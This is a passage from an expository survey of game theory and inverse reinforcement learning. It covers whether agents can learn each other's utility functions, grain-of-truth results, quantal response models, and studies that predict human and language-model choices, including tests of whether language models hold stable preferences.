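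The contribution game with costs uniform on 0 to 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent's beliefs are the usual ones until some level, where one agent is certain that the other's cost is above 1 and that the other will therefore never pay. If this odd belief is at level 1, the agent itself holds it about the other, so it always pays. If it is at level 2, the agent thinks the other holds it about the agent, so it expects the other always to pay and never pays itself. Each further level reverses the agent's choice, so an agent with the odd belief at level 31 always pays and one with it at level 32 never does. We would have to know the agent's beliefs to more than 30 levels to tell these two cases apart.

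If costs run from 0 to 2, the same odd belief hardly matters, because each level halves its effect. At level 31, it changes the agent's threshold by less than a billionth.

That difference reflects a general result by Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris, which Manea also presents. If only one action survives removal for a type, the same action is the only survivor for every type whose beliefs are close enough. Someone who learns enough about an agent's beliefs, up to a high but finite level, can therefore be sure of the prediction. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem is a problem only where several actions survive, and in those games rationality and the prior already left the prediction unsettled. The theorem shows that a rule for choosing an equilibrium can't reliably settle it either, since tiny changes in beliefs at very high levels can overturn the choice.

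Agents that reason to a limited depth also avoid the strange effects of beliefs at high levels, because an agent that considers only three levels has no belief at level 31 that could affect its choice.

Beliefs can fall short of common knowledge with less damage than in the e-mail game. Suppose that neither player can observe the state, but that in the good state somebody makes a single announcement, which each player independently has a 99 per cent chance of hearing. A player who hears it is 99 per cent sure that the other has heard it too. If the other player joins whenever they hear it, joining is worth 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.39, which is better than staying out. So both can join after hearing the announcement, even though neither is certain that the other heard it. This works when a hundred confirmations in the e-mail game didn't, because the players' confidence stays at 99 per cent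 at every level instead of dropping to about one half at the last message. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed more generally that high confidence at every level can stand in for common knowledge.

A prior published where all the agents are likely to read it would work much like the announcement, but it still wouldn't settle which equilibrium they play.

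## Can agents learn each other's utility functions from behaviour?

Agents who meet repeatedly can start from a shared prior over utility functions and update it on what they see each other do. In the contribution game with costs from 0 to 2, an agent contributes only if its cost is at most 2/3. If the agents meet again the next day with the same costs, an agent that saw the other contribute knows that the other's cost is between 0 and 2/3, or between 2/3 and 2 if it saw the other refuse. Watching the other in more varied situations should narrow the range further.

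Learning utility functions from behaviour can fail in two ways. Several utility functions may fit the same behaviour, and then an observer can't tell them apart however long it watches. The observed agent may also behave differently because another agent is learning from it. If an agent pays on the first day, it shows that its cost is low, and the other agent may then leave it to pay on the second day too. An agent that foresees this may refuse to pay on the first day even if paying would be worthwhile that day. The threshold of 2/3 then no longer applies, so inferences based on it fail too.

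### Utility functions that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all utility functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. The set always includes a function that gives every outcome the same number, because every choice is then optimal. Similarly, *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points out that constant payoffs in a game make every combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Another function that always fits gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

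A sensible prior would give these functions little weight, but some ambiguities are harder to dismiss. Suppose a robot values a payoff one step later at 90 per cent of the same payoff now. We change its utility function by adding 10 for every step that it starts in the kitchen and subtracting 9 whenever it chooses to go or stay there. The 9 it loses equals the present value of the 10 it gains a step later, so the ranking of plans stays the same and the robot behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that we could make this kind of change with any number for each state, and that no amount of data from the same environment would reveal it.

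A different environment can expose it. If the kitchen door starts to jam half the time, a robot with the changed function loses 9 for a later gain worth 4.5 on average, and may stop trying to get in. A robot with the original function has no such reason to stop. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2021 proof that two environments that work differently enough identify the utility function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

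Economists usually also make the strong assumption that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. Even when this holds where we watched the agent, it may not be enough to predict the agent elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for ordinary patients, two in five of whom have healthy blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

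The records don't show how the other three in five would respond to treatment after this change. One set of beliefs that fits all the records implies that the first treatment will succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and the second in 80 per cent. Another set that fits them all implies 80 and 40 per cent. So we can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though we know what it wants and that it chooses well. The records narrow the AI's beliefs only a little, since it must believe that the second treatment's success rate is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than the first's. In other cases, such bounds rule out some decisions.

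### Preferences or mistakes

Ann always orders coffee when a café offers coffee and tea. Here are three explanations:

| How Ann chooses | What Ann wants |
| --- | --- |
| She picks what she wants most | Coffee |
| She picks what she wants least | Tea |
| She orders coffee whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's preferences into behaviour. If we assume nothing about the planner, every utility function is compatible with everything a person does.

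One might reply that the first row is simply the best explanation because it is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring simplicity as the universal prior does, by the length of the shortest program:

1. Any explanation of a person's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct that behaviour. Its program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
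2. An explanation like the one in the third row needs only a few more instructions than that program, so it is close to the shortest possible.
3. A realistic explanation also has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the program longer.

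Suppose the third, empty kind of explanation takes 1,010 bits and the realistic one takes 1,200. The universal prior then favours the empty one by a factor of 2¹⁹⁰. Evidence can't change this ratio, because both explanations fit everything the person does.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. But their point about reversed preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the utility function in any explanation takes only a few instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. It also makes the same predictions in every environment.

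The mirror image is harmless if we only want to predict Ann, but it matters to someone who wants to help her or find a fair bargain with her, and who might bring her tea if they believed it. The empty explanation is worse for prediction, because we can't use it to predict what Ann will do when the café runs out of coffee.

Modelling Ann by a utility function assumes that she chooses rationally, which excludes the second and third rows. Every consistent mistake then counts as a preference, so someone who loses at chess every day appears to want to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about the planner *normative*, because observation alone can't establish them. They add that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Two agents learning each other's utility functions would similarly need to share a prior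 over planners as well as over utility functions.

### Allowing for random mistakes

An observer can make a weaker assumption by using the softer choice rule from the tiger game, under which an agent is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. The observer then has to separate how much the agent cares about the outcomes from how reliably it chooses. For example, a player with β = 0.5 who has heard one growl listens 94 per cent of the time, and a player with β = 1 behaves identically if all its payoffs are half as large.

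*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this problem in zero-sum games where both players choose by such a rule, and resolves it by fixing the overall scale of the payoffs in advance. If the assumed scale is ten times too large, the estimate of how randomly the players choose will be ten times too large as well, but the relative sizes of the payoffs will still be right.

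Random mistakes can help an observer learn someone's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still discovering what they like, such as a new user of a film service. If the observer knows only that the user's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero, the observer can learn the user's favourite in each situation but can't be sure of learning more. A user who rates thrillers 10 and comedies 9 may end up watching only thrillers, and so may a user who rates thrillers 10 and comedies 2.

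If the user instead settles into the softer rule, the observer can learn how large the differences in utility are. At β = 1, someone who picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time values them about 1 more than comedies, since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. The size of these differences matters for predicting behaviour in games. In the stag hunt, a hunter likes catching a stag best, but we need to know how much more he values it than a hare to work out how confident he must be that the other hunter will join him before he tries for it.

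### Watching players in a game

An agent in a game responds to what it expects its rivals to do, so its behaviour can hide part of its utility function. Suppose a firm gains 4 by entering a market if its rival stays out and loses 2 if the rival enters too. If the rival enters half the time, the firm expects to gain 1 by entering. It would behave the same way if entering gained it 1 regardless of what the rival did. To distinguish these two utility functions, an observer needs to see how the firm behaves when the rival enters at a different rate.

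*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) works out how much variation an observer needs to identify payoffs in a game that moves between *M* states, such as good and bad market conditions. If the rivals have *B* possible combinations of actions, the observer must see at least (*MB* − 1)/(*M* − 1) different rival policies, rounded up. With two states and one rival who either enters or stays out, the minimum is three. The observer must also see two different ways in which actions affect the next state, for the same reason that the robot's observer needed the jammed door.

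Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Entering 50, 50.1 and 50.2 per cent of the time counts as three different policies for a rival, but the firm will hardly react to the difference. Liu and Lin show that when rivals' policies vary a tenth as much, the observer needs about a hundred times as much data. If the firm's payoff depends on two rivals jointly, the observer needs about ten thousand times as much.

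The analysis also covered American and Southwest on US airline routes where both appear. Southwest was active 95.4 per cent of the time, so American's response to its absence was hard to observe. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoff had a range of plausible values 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour varied by only 8.9. Narrowing the range to 8.9 would take about 35 times as much information.

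When the data don't identify one utility function, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) recommends recovering the whole set that fits. A Bayesian agent would spread its belief over this set according to its prior. If some functions always predict the same behaviour, further observation won't change their relative probabilities. Two agents with the same prior and evidence will agree on these probabilities, but both may favour the wrong function.

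### Matching pennies for prizes

In the examples so far, the agent acts as if no one is watching. When two agents try to predict each other, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned" (Young, 2007, *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*). *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proved that in some games this makes it impossible for rational players to learn to predict each other, even if they play forever.

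In their example, A and B each show heads or tails once a day, and the loser buys the winner a prize:

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a coke |
| **A shows tails** | A buys B some chips | B buys A a milkshake |

If every prize were a dollar and both players wanted money, each would show heads half the time in the only Nash equilibrium, and both would know this. But with the prizes in the table, each player knows only its own tastes.

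In the general version, a player's utility for each outcome is a standard payoff, here 1 for winning and −1 for losing, plus a small error. Before the first day, Harsanyi's opening lottery draws each error independently from a continuous distribution on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2, and the errors then stay fixed. This distribution is the shared prior. It is common knowledge, but each player sees only its own errors.

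Each day, each player forecasts the probability that the other will show heads. Foster and Young compare this forecast with the probability the other player uses, not with the side that player shows. A player *learns to predict* if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero over time. This definition allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

For players who care only about the current day, the argument goes like this:

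1. Suppose both forecasts are good. As in rock-paper-scissors, any pair of certain choices would give one player a reason to switch, so at least one player must be randomising.
2. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected utility. Suppose B's utility is 1.04 for the coke, 0.98 for the chips, −1 for buying an ice cream and −1.02 for buying a milkshake. B is then indifferent only if it thinks A will show heads with probability 2/4.04, or about 0.495.
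3. B's forecast depends only on its initial beliefs and on what both players have shown so far. After ten days there are 4¹⁰ possible records, or about a million, so there are at most about a million forecasts B could make. B's own tastes don't affect the forecast, because they tell B nothing about A's.
4. The forecast that would make B indifferent varies continuously with B's errors. The probability that it exactly equals one of those million numbers is zero. It remains zero over all the days together, and the same goes for A.

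So on every day, at least one player makes a bad forecast. James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for such short-sighted players.

Foster and Young extended the result to patient players, who might use threats and promises that don't involve randomising. If both players predict well, neither can expect to gain much overall, because the game is almost zero-sum and each can get about 0 by showing heads half the time. If one player were nearly certain to show heads on some day, the other could win almost 1 that day and randomise from then on, which would give it more than it expects to gain overall. So both players have to randomise for many days in a row. They must then be indifferent between showing heads on all of those days and showing tails on all of them, and Foster and Young prove that this also has probability zero.

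Their theorem covers all finite two-player zero-sum games in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability. If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the errors it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play doesn't settle close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any initial beliefs, any degree of patience and any learning rule that uses only observed actions.

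A more accurate prior doesn't solve the problem. When λ is tiny, the players know each other's utility functions almost exactly before they start, and the theorem still applies. It stops applying only when λ is zero, as with the dollar prizes.

### Right on average, wrong about each opponent

The theorem covers all initial beliefs, so it applies even to players who condition correctly on the shared prior and on everything they have seen. On the first day, half of B's possible types show heads and half show tails, so A gives each side a 50 per cent chance. This forecast is exactly right as an average over types, but almost every type prefers one side and is sure to show it, so the forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points for almost every B that A could meet.

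Learning more about B's utility function doesn't help A predict B's next move. Suppose the players care only about the current day and λ is 0.1. If A ever gave a probability above 52.5 per cent that B would show heads, every type of A would show heads. B would know this, so every type of B would show tails, and A's forecast would be wrong even on average. The same reasoning rules out forecasts below 47.5 per cent, so A's forecasts always stay between these limits, although B is always certain what it will do. A rules out some of B's possible utility functions each day, but the remaining types are always split almost evenly between showing heads and showing tails next.

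According to Foster and Young, Jordan also proved that such players' forecasts converge to the Nash equilibria of the game when the players condition correctly on what play reveals about their types. In the prize game, A's forecast approaches the probability with which B would show heads in equilibrium, but B doesn't randomise in that way. An outside observer who counts heads over many days may also see frequencies close to equilibrium. So the shared prior can be good for predicting a population or a long-run average and still be useless for predicting the next move. Someone who secretly read B's code could see B's tastes and method of forecasting, and so would win every day.

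The argument relies on exact rationality. A player who follows the softer choice rule randomises even when heads is slightly better than tails, so the step about indifference doesn't apply. This removes this obstacle to such players learning to predict each other, but doesn't prove that they would.

### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players can learn to predict each other in an infinitely repeated game. In their model, each player has a prior over the strategies the others might use in the whole game, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. If every prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, all players learn to predict each other and their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

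Even a small probability on B's real strategy is enough. Suppose A gives it 1/100, and the strategy never randomises. A's forecasts must then give the whole sequence of B's moves a probability of at least 1/100, however long the game lasts. That probability halves each time A gives only a 50 per cent chance to the move B makes, which can happen at most six times because a seventh would bring it below 1/100. In the prize game with correct conditioning, A's forecasts stay close to 50 per cent forever, so A's prior can't contain a grain of truth.

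Players in this model don't need to know or learn each other's utility functions, because their priors are over strategies and they don't assume the others are rational. But if the others are rational, each player's prior has to include best responses to similar priors.

This works for some small sets of strategies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One of them never defects first. A player who believes the opponent's strategy is in this set will cooperate until it thinks the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever. That is also a strategy in the set, so the prior contains a grain of truth. But if we add tit for tat to the set, some best responses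 fall outside it.

John Nachbar argued from 1997 onwards that a grain of truth is hard to achieve in general. Foster and Young illustrate this with their prize game. Suppose A and B each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and initially consider all values of it equally likely. After seeing *h* heads in *n* days, A expects B to show heads with probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This forecast almost never makes A indifferent between heads and tails, so A shows heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others. B does the same. Neither shows heads with a fixed probability, so each has given zero probability to the strategy the other uses.

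Nachbar's theorem applies to matching pennies and similar games. It shows that no set of strategies can have all four of these properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, there is one that doesn't, and that only takes actions to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
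- The set always contains a nearly best response for each player.

### The solutions with reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the grain-of-truth problem for the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that correctly answers questions about programs that consult it. This set includes all ordinary computable strategies. It also includes the best responses of players whose priors cover the whole set, because those players can use the oracle to work out what to do.

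In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They constructed a prior over the whole set that meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and proved that players who use it come close to a Nash equilibrium in any known, computable repeated game. They also showed that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had stated as a requirement.

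These results don't contradict Foster and Young's, because the assumptions differ:

| | Foster and Young | Wyeth and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **What players are unsure about** | Payoffs from a continuous range | Strategies from a countable list |
| **Prior probability of the truth** | Zero for any exact payoffs | Above zero for every strategy on the list |
| **Exact ties between actions** | Have probability zero | The oracle can create them |
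| **How players learn** | Any rule that uses observed actions | Bayesian updating with a shared oracle |
| **Result** | Someone never learns to predict | All players learn to predict |

Ties in expected utility are crucial because players who predict each other well in matching pennies have to randomise, and rational players randomise only when they are indifferent. Some programs in the players' priors never finish, and the oracle has to assign probabilities to what they would have done. This leaves enough freedom to make the expected utilities of heads and tails exactly equal. Foster and Young's continuous errors would break such ties.

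Nachbar's theorem does not rule out the oracle strategies because they lack its third property. Suppose we number all the programs. On day *t*, one strategy queries the oracle for what program *t* is more likely to do and does the opposite. Every program that never randomises will differ from this strategy on at least one day, whereas the third property would require one of them to follow it every day.

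If players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth may not be enough to bring them close to an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could win more often by sometimes showing tails. But each player's prior gives a high probability to getting nothing forever if it departs from its pattern. Neither tests this belief, so they never come close to an equilibrium.

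*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player try actions that a Bayesian player might consider too risky. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

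All players have to use the same oracle, and many different oracles are possible. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption raises the same problem as the shared prior, since something has to give the players the same oracle before they meet.

Even when these players learn to predict each other, they learn only about situations that occur. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players may both start defecting because each expects the other to do so soon. After that, both will correctly predict defection in every round, but neither will find out how long the other would have kept cooperating.

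## How well do utility models predict people and AI systems?

Real players reason less exactly than the players in these theorems. To test a utility model, researchers give real players a game with known payoffs and compare their choices with the model's predictions. A model that assumes perfect rationality soon fails because people make mistakes.

### Quantal response

The smallest repair is to let players make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Under *quantal response*, a player chooses action *a* with probability

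P(*a*) = exp(λ × U(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ × U(*b*))

where U(*a*) is the expected utility of *a* and the sum runs over all the player's actions *b*. This is the softer choice rule from the tiger game, with λ in place of β. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always making a best response. The modeller adds only one number to the utility model.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating, a player defects with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ)). This probability is 62 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 95 per cent at λ = 3.

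In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player responds in this way to the other's actual probabilities, including mistakes. If both hunters in the stag hunt choose stag with probability *q*, then *q* must equal 1/(1 + exp(λ(2 − 3*q*))). At λ = 1 the only solution is about 0.20. At λ = 5 there are three solutions, near 0, 0.74 and 0.99, so there is again more than one equilibrium to choose from. To choose one, theorists usually start from λ = 0, where *q* is one half, and follow the solution as λ rises. In the stag hunt this leads to hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium.

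Like β, λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, so its fitted value changes by a factor of 100 when the payoffs are in dollars instead of cents.

### People in one-shot games

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten published datasets covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to 90% of the games, then scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the other 10%. They repeated this with many splits.

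In 82 per cent of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to an action that some participant took. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that Nash players choose at random some of the time, and estimated how often from the data. Even with this adjustment, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the datasets. The participants in one of those two were senior finance and accounting students, which may explain why Nash equilibrium did better there.

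Quantal response equilibrium predicted better on about half of the datasets, and the models of limited reasoning, level-k and cognitive hierarchy, predicted better on the other half. The best of the published models was *quantal level-k*, which combines the two ideas. Its players reason at level 0, 1 or 2 and respond quantally, and level-2 players can be wrong about how reliably level-1 players choose the better action. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found a simpler model that combines quantal response with a cognitive hierarchy and predicts better than quantal level-k.

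People also reasoned less deeply than earlier work had suggested. Camerer and colleagues had recommended an average level of 1.5 for the cognitive hierarchy model, the figure used in the example of the two firms. In the pooled data, the estimate was between 0.51 and 0.59. At an average of 0.55, about 58 per cent of players are at level 0 and don't reason about the game, compared with 22 per cent at an average of 1.5. However, the model can explain mistakes only as level-0 play, so some of the players it counts as level 0 may have reasoned about the game and made a mistake.

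*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson et al., 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people across 2,416 generated games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 games against changing opponents, with no feedback between games, so they could not learn from experience. One randomly chosen game determined a bonus of up to 50 cents.

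They scored each model by its *completeness*, which is 0 per cent for random guessing and 100 per cent for a neural network trained directly on the choices:

| Model | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with quantal response and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2 with the same, plus beliefs about the other player's mistakes | 86% |
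| The same level-2 model, with the size of both players' mistakes varying by game | 96% |

Even 24 per cent overstates the accuracy of Nash equilibrium, since it measures only how well the predictions track differences between games. The average squared error of Nash equilibrium was almost twice that of random guessing (0.163 against 0.088), because Nash equilibrium often predicts that everybody will choose the same action.

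The level-1 result matters most for modelling people by their utility functions. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent chooses at random, so the model does not use the opponent's payoffs. It still closes 82 per cent of the gap between guessing and the neural network. Adding a step of reasoning about the opponent (level 2) helped only when the model also allowed for people misjudging how reliably the opponent chooses. Without that allowance, the level-2 model scored 79 per cent, slightly worse than level 1.

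Letting λ vary between games gave the largest remaining improvement. People chose more reliably when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff, and less reliably when a game took more steps of reasoning or gave the players very unequal payoffs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, 1,008 people took longer and felt less sure of their answers in the games that Zhu and colleagues had classed as complex. A modeller who measures someone's λ in an easy game therefore can't assume it will be the same in a hard one.

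These scores describe how well a model predicts the share of people who choose each action. If a model correctly predicts that 60 per cent will choose A, assuming that each opponent will choose A will still be wrong for 40 per cent of them. The models therefore predict a particular person's choice less well than their completeness suggests.

### Predicting behaviour from inferred scripts

An observer who watches one person for a while might do better to look for a routine than a goal. Someone at a crossing waits for the green light and then walks, and we can predict this without knowing where they are going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a system called ROTE on this idea. It works as follows:

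1. A language model reads a record of what the agent saw and did, and writes many short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour.
2. ROTE runs each program on the recorded situations. It gives probability 1 − ε to the action the program outputs and splits ε among the other actions, so one mismatch doesn't eliminate a program.
3. It multiplies these probabilities together and by the program's prior probability, as Bayes' rule requires. It can also replace unlikely programs with new ones.
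4. It runs the most probable programs in the current situation and adds up their predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. Each match then has probability 0.9 and each mismatch 0.02, so each extra match makes a program 45 times as likely. If two programs had equal priors, then after 20 actions a program with 18 matches is 45², or about 2,000, times as likely as one with 16.

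These programs are guesses based on behaviour, and the agent's real source code may look quite different. In the tests, one agent walked clockwise along the outer wall of a grid. Another planned a path from corner to corner, and its code penalised touching coloured blocks. On a grid with no blocks near the edge, the two would follow the same route. An observer could infer a script that perfectly matched the second agent's moves on that grid and still be surprised when it went around a block, while someone who had read its code would expect the detour.

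In the first test, agents could move around a grid and carry coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten programs, ranging from simple patrols to agents that searched for pairs of blue blocks. They also asked ten people to do the same ten tasks in their own way. In the second test, language-model agents did chores in a simulated household, and the system had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

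Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three alternatives. AutoToM has a language model propose goals and beliefs, then uses Bayesian inference to work out which would have led to the observed actions. It is the closest of the three to a utility model. Another method simply asked a language model for the next action, and a third trained a neural network to imitate the agents. The table shows the best result for each method that used a language model, with the accuracy of random guessing for comparison:

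| Method | Programs on the grid, several steps ahead | People on the grid, several steps ahead | Household agents, next tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Language model asked directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE also beat the imitating network in all three cases. When Jha and colleagues moved an agent to a new grid without showing ROTE any further behaviour, its programs predicted less accurately than on the original grid but still better than the alternatives. ROTE was slow to make a first prediction because it had to write the programs, but each later prediction took almost no time.

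The comparison is weak evidence against modelling agents by their goals. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three columns, and with two of the three language models it scored zero everywhere. That suggests this implementation failed, since even a crude goal-based model should beat guessing when an agent is carrying blocks to a corner. All the language models were small, with 8 or 16 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably improve both methods. The people in the test were also following instructions that described scripts, which favours a method that looks for scripts.

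In a further study, 25 people predicted other people's moves, and ROTE predicted the next move about as accurately as they did. ROTE did better on repetitive tasks such as walking in an L shape, while the human predictors did better on some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Unlike ROTE, the human predictors had seen three earlier examples of each agent's behaviour.

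ROTE's accuracy depended on its setup. Having the language model summarise its observations before writing programs made little difference on the grid, but reduced accuracy in the household from 54 to 16 per cent. Requiring the programs to switch between a few fixed internal states also lowered accuracy there. Jha and colleagues suggest that reasoning about goals may suit such settings better.

### Agents and devices

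An observer can let the behaviour decide between a goal and a script. Orseau and colleagues did this for the triangle that moves among four coloured balloons. They call a system an *agent* if they describe it by a goal, and a *device* if they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs. Giving both kinds of description a prior probability of one half, they calculate

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

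where M_g is the average probability that the possible goals give to the observed moves, and M_d is the same average for the possible reactive rules.

For each goal, the calculation finds the best moves from every position and averages over all possible error rates. If an agent makes 20 moves in a row that are each the only best move for one goal, they have probability 1/21 under that goal. With four equally likely goals, M_g is at least 1/84. A device description estimates the triangle's response separately for each situation. It assigns the first move in any new situation a probability of only 1/4, and after *n* identical responses in that situation, it assigns the same response a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4).

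The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

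The difference of 6.9 in the third row means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. The detour in the fourth row still counts as goal-directed, because the balloon was hard to reach and no reactive rule explained the route well.

In another run, the triangle changed its target partway through. The agent description with one fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent description scored 30.3. Someone whose utility model predicts badly should therefore check whether the agent's goal has changed before abandoning goal-based models.

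The test only compares the descriptions it includes. It left out the goal of avoiding walls, for example, which someone might attribute to the wall-following triangle. In the last row, the device description has a probability of 0.92, yet both descriptions did worse than giving every move a probability of 1/4, which would score 138.6. An observer also needs to compare the descriptions with this baseline.

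The choice of prior also matters. If the devices include every possible program, some of them will plan towards goals. Any agent can then be described as a device by including the planner's code, which adds a fixed length to the description, so the distinction between agents and devices becomes less clear. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises long computation, which increases the penalty for describing an agent this way.

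An observer can predict an agent's behavior by combining the forecasts of different descriptions, weighting each forecast by the current probability of its description. ROTE does this with programs, and the same calculation could include both goals and scripts.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

Before using a utility model to predict a language model, we need to know whether one utility function fits its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and repeated this for a total of 20 times per pair, 10 of them with the options in reverse order.

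They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for example, the model chooses the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of its choices on pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. More capable models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility, which they must do for a utility model to work in games.

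These results show that the choices aren't noise, but the fitted utility function is a list of 500 means and variances, so it can't predict a choice about an outcome that isn't on the list. Averaging over both orders of the options also makes a model that always picks the first option look the same as one that is indifferent.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) looked for such effects in twelve models. They point out that a language model picks each word by the quantal response formula. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word and samples with probabilities proportional to exp(logit/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. If we treat the logits as utilities, λ is 1/τ. However, the formula would fit any set of scores, so the fit is not evidence that the preferences are stable. To be stable, the scores have to stay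 the same when only the presentation changes.

Buchanan and Foster had the models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models almost never ranked investments in a cycle, and all twelve were averse to risk, though to different degrees. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change its score. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could also change scores, and with them how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other. These changes mostly preserved the order of preference but altered its strength, which can affect predictions in games, as in the stag hunt.

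Other work has found similar instability. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, which found that measures of models' cultural values changed with the format and phrasing of the questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that Mazeika and colleagues measured what models say they prefer, and cites research that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models reveal through their behaviour.

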